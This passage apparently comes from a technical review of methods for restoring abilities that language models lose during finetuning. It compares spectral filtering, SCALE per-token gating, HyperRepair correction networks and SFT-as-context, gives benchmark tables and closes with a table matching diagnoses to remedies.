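| Largest individual entries only | 0.50 | 92.7 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| Random entries only | 0.35 | 92.4 | 47.3 | 79.7 |

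Every method, including random deletion, restored most of the model's mathematical ability. The filter stood out only because it preserved more of the finetuning gains. Showing that the small components cause the damage would require adding them alone to the base model and checking whether its mathematical ability collapses.

Some results also suggest that small components are not just noise. Finetuning Qwen3.5-4B on ReClor, a set of logical reading questions, hardly changed its score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, but applying the filter afterward cut the score from 47.1% to 28.9%, so the small components must have been useful there. Palit and colleagues restored factual recall by removing the largest component of each weight change, which this filter would normally keep. Both edits are therefore worth trying.

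Filtering different parts of the network can help locate the damage. In the Winogrande model, filtering the MLP weights raised GSM8K to 89.2%, while filtering the attention weights left it at 58.5%. Both versions also filtered the embeddings. The same test on a Llama model was uninformative because finetuning had done so little damage.

These results don't establish that the finetuned model still had its old abilities, because the repaired model consists of the base weights plus part of the change. The MedQA result does show that a model can have the components carrying the medical skill and still do mathematics well, so gaining that skill did not require losing the mathematics. Palit and colleagues' edit is better evidence of hidden knowledge, because a single direction per matrix is unlikely to store hundreds of facts.

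The filter also doesn't identify features, because the relationship between components and features can be many-to-many. Running a frozen base-model dictionary before and after the repair would show which features returned.

### Scaling the change at each token

A fixed edit treats every input alike. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, introduce SCALE, which adjusts the finetuning change separately at each token and in each adapted module. They first finetune a model with LoRA, then freeze both the base weights $W$ and the learned change $\Delta W$. For an input $h$, the module's output becomes

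$$u = Wh + \lambda\,\Delta W h$$

where a small trainable gate computes $\lambda$ from $h$. If $Wh$ is 2 and $\Delta W h$ is 3, the output is 5 at $\lambda = 1$, as in the finetuned model, and 2 at $\lambda = 0$, as in the base model. At $\lambda = -1$ the gate reverses the change and the output is −1. At $\lambda = 2$ it extends the change and the output is 8.

The gates start at $\lambda = 1$ and train on 20,000 examples, with the sole aim of making the model's next-token predictions less uncertain. Li and colleagues justify this with a simplified case in which there are only two possible answers. Let $m$ be the right answer's lead over the wrong one, $p$ its probability, and $a_i$ the amount that module $i$ adds to the lead. The uncertainty $H$ then changes with that module's gate as

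$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \lambda_i} = -m\,p(1-p)\,a_i$$

Training that reduces uncertainty strengthens the modules that support the right answer when that answer scores higher than the wrong one. If the wrong answer scores higher, $m$ is negative and the same training reinforces the mistake.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

| Model | Maths, base | Maths, finetuned | Maths, SCALE | General, base | General, finetuned | General, SCALE |
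|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.2 | 15.5 | 37.8 | 25.7 | 31.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | 21.9 | 43.6 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.0 | 20.0 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 48.2 | 48.3 |

These scores are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues trained gates with 42 ranges for $\lambda$ and report the one that did best on the test benchmarks. Repeating the training with three seeds gave almost the same result for the 1.5B model, but those runs used a range already chosen using those benchmarks.

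Ordinary finetuning had not lowered any of the general averages, so SCALE mainly tests whether the new skill can be corrected. Its results suggest that the finetuning change both helped and hindered mathematics. Switching the change off wherever it increased uncertainty, even without trained gates, raised the 1.5B model's mathematics score from 15.5 to 22.6, above the scores of both the base and finetuned models.

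The trained gates did more than switch between the two models. On mathematics, they reversed the change in about 40% of cases and extended it in another 40%. Preventing reversal lowered the scores by 17 points in the 1.5B model and 9 points in the 7B model, but raised the score by about 3 points in one test on code.

If reversing a finetuning change improves scores, that is weak evidence that finetuning suppressed something, because reversal moves the model past its base state. The answers might also improve just because the model is more confident. Training the same gates on a random weight change of equal size would test for that. Li and colleagues use "feature" to mean a module's entire contribution. Each gate acts on that whole contribution, so reversing anything harmful in it also reverses anything useful.

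### Adding a repair network

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the finetuned weights alone and add a small network beside them. It reads activations from six layers of the finetuned model and computes a correction $c$, which it adds to the final hidden state just before the model predicts a token:

$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h_{\text{final}} + \lambda(x)\,c$$

The gate $\lambda(x)$ depends on the prompt. Training pushes it towards 1 on general questions and towards 0 on questions from the finetuning domain, where the model should behave as before.

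Training such a network for every finetuned model would take a lot of compute, so the researchers train a second network, the generator, to produce repair networks. They first train a repair network for each of nine models finetuned from the same base and record how finetuning changed the average activation at each layer on 150 general prompts. The generator learns to turn this record into the weights of a repair network. It can then repair a new model from the same base in under a minute, without any data from the new model's domain. The repair network adds about 0.13% to the parameter count and runs at every generated token.

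The main test used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each finetuned with LoRA on three domains not used to train the generator. Repair raised the finetuned models' average on 15 general benchmarks from about 82% of the base models' average to 93.4%, recovering roughly 62% of the loss, and kept 99.5% of their domain scores. It worked better on Qwen, where the average fell from 63.3 to 54.0 and recovered to 61.2, than on Llama, where it fell from 57.1 to 45.3 and recovered to 51.2.

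Some of the recovery is probably new learning, because the repair networks and the generator train on examples from the same 15 benchmarks. On one of them, a repaired Qwen model scored 65.4, compared with 53.8 before the repair and 51.4 for the base model. Restoring a hidden ability would not normally raise a model's score that far above the base model's.

The mathematics results are harder to explain this way. After finetuning on SNIPS-7, a dataset for classifying voice-assistant requests, Qwen's score on the MATH benchmark fell from 39.3 to 0.0. The repair raised it to 35.8. A repair network of 9.6 million parameters is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from about 7,500 training problems, so most of the ability probably still came from the frozen model. This is the best evidence for hidden ability from any of these repairs, because the repair doesn't replace any of the finetuned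 model's computation with the base model's. A stricter control would attach the same repair network to a model that had never been good at mathematics.

Much of the damage may also be common to all the finetuned models. When every Qwen model was given the same repair network, with no information about the model's activations, the general average lost only 2.2 points of its total gain of about 7. A shared problem with answer format would fit this result, especially since many of the finetuning tasks require only a short label. The correction is applied after the last layer, so it can't show which earlier features finetuning weakened or redirected.

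### Letting the base model answer

The simplest way to preserve a model's old abilities is to keep using the version from before finetuning. In SFT-as-context, from Tang, Hua and colleagues, the finetuned model answers the question first. The earlier model then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final response. All the earlier models had already been instruction-tuned.

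| Test | Parent | Finetuned | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| CoQA, coding models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Replies about meals in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

Across 19 pairs of models, the method kept 92.0% of the finetuning gains and recovered 94.2% of the losses in general ability. The coding model that lost 73.4 points on CoQA scored within 0.8 points of its parent there, while keeping 39.8 of its 41.8-point gain in coding. The method can also combine old and new abilities in one response, such as an accurate nutritional estimate written in the user's language. It needs both models and a second round of generation for every question.

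A second round of generation is not enough by itself. When the finetuned nutrition models received their own answers as context, they replied in the user's language only 1.3% of the time. When the parent models received their own answers, their average error in estimating nutrition rose slightly on English descriptions, from 35.3 to 36.6. On descriptions in other languages, it fell from 85.6 to 77.4, but SFT-as-context reduced it to 63.6.

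SFT-as-context should work equally well whether finetuning hid an ability or erased it, because the parent model supplies the ability. Its results therefore can't distinguish the two cases. The two models exchange only text, so the method also gives no information about features. Its score is still a useful target for other repairs, since it shows what is possible when both models remain intact.

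### When a repair costs some of the new skill

If finetuning changed a feature that both old and new tasks need, a fixed repair may improve the old task only by making the new one worse. For example, suppose later layers read the feature along $(1, 0)$ for the old task and along $(0, 1)$ for the new one. In the base model the feature's vector is $(1, 0)$, which gives the old task a signal of 1 and the new task a signal of 0. Finetuning turns the vector to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Averaging the two vectors gives $(0.8, 0.4)$, which raises the old task's signal from 0.6 to 0.8 but halves the new task's from 0.8 to 0.4. If the new skill had its own separate vector, a repair could restore the old feature without weakening the new skill.

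However, losing some of the new skill during restoration doesn't prove that the tasks share features. The spectral filter removed 7.6 of the 19.4 points that Llama had gained on ReClor, although none of the nine general benchmark scores had fallen by three points or more. The new skill was probably spread over many small components, which the filter discards. Abro and Tahir acknowledge this weakness.

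HyperRepair gives a slightly better hint of a conflict between general and domain performance. With the correction always on, Qwen's general scores rose but its domain scores fell. The gate avoided most of that drop by adjusting the correction to each prompt. The drop could occur because the two kinds of task share features, or because the correction disrupts the short answers the domain tasks require. Checking whether the features that changed most under the repair are active on both kinds of task could help distinguish these explanations.

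### Choosing a first remedy

The spectral filter takes little compute, so it is a good first experiment when both the base and finetuned weights are available. Investigators should choose any repair's settings on one set of questions and report the result on another. If they want to claim that the model had a hidden ability, they should also exclude examples of that ability from the repair's training data.

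In the table, "tested" means that an experiment supports the remedy for that diagnosis, and "inferred" means that the match follows from the mechanism.

| Diagnosis | First remedy | Sign that it has worked | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | Finetune again at a lower rate, with smaller batches if necessary | Other abilities stay near the base model's level at the same target score | Tested, though lower rates did not remove every loss |
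| Suppressed features | Filter the weight change, or finetune again with a penalty on losing those features | The features fire again on their old texts, and the ability recovers more than with random features | Inferred. Filtering restores scores, and penalising overall feature drift reduces forgetting, but neither result isolates base-only features |
| Overwritten shared features | Add a correction that depends on the prompt, as in HyperRepair | Old abilities recover without the drop in the new skill that a constant correction causes | Inferred. The gate works, but no experiment links its success to shared features |
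| Erased knowledge | Use SFT-as-context, or restart from the base model with a pull towards its original weights | The system recalls facts that appear in neither the finetuning data nor the repair data | Inferred for SFT-as-context. The pull preserved representations in Luo and colleagues' small transformers |
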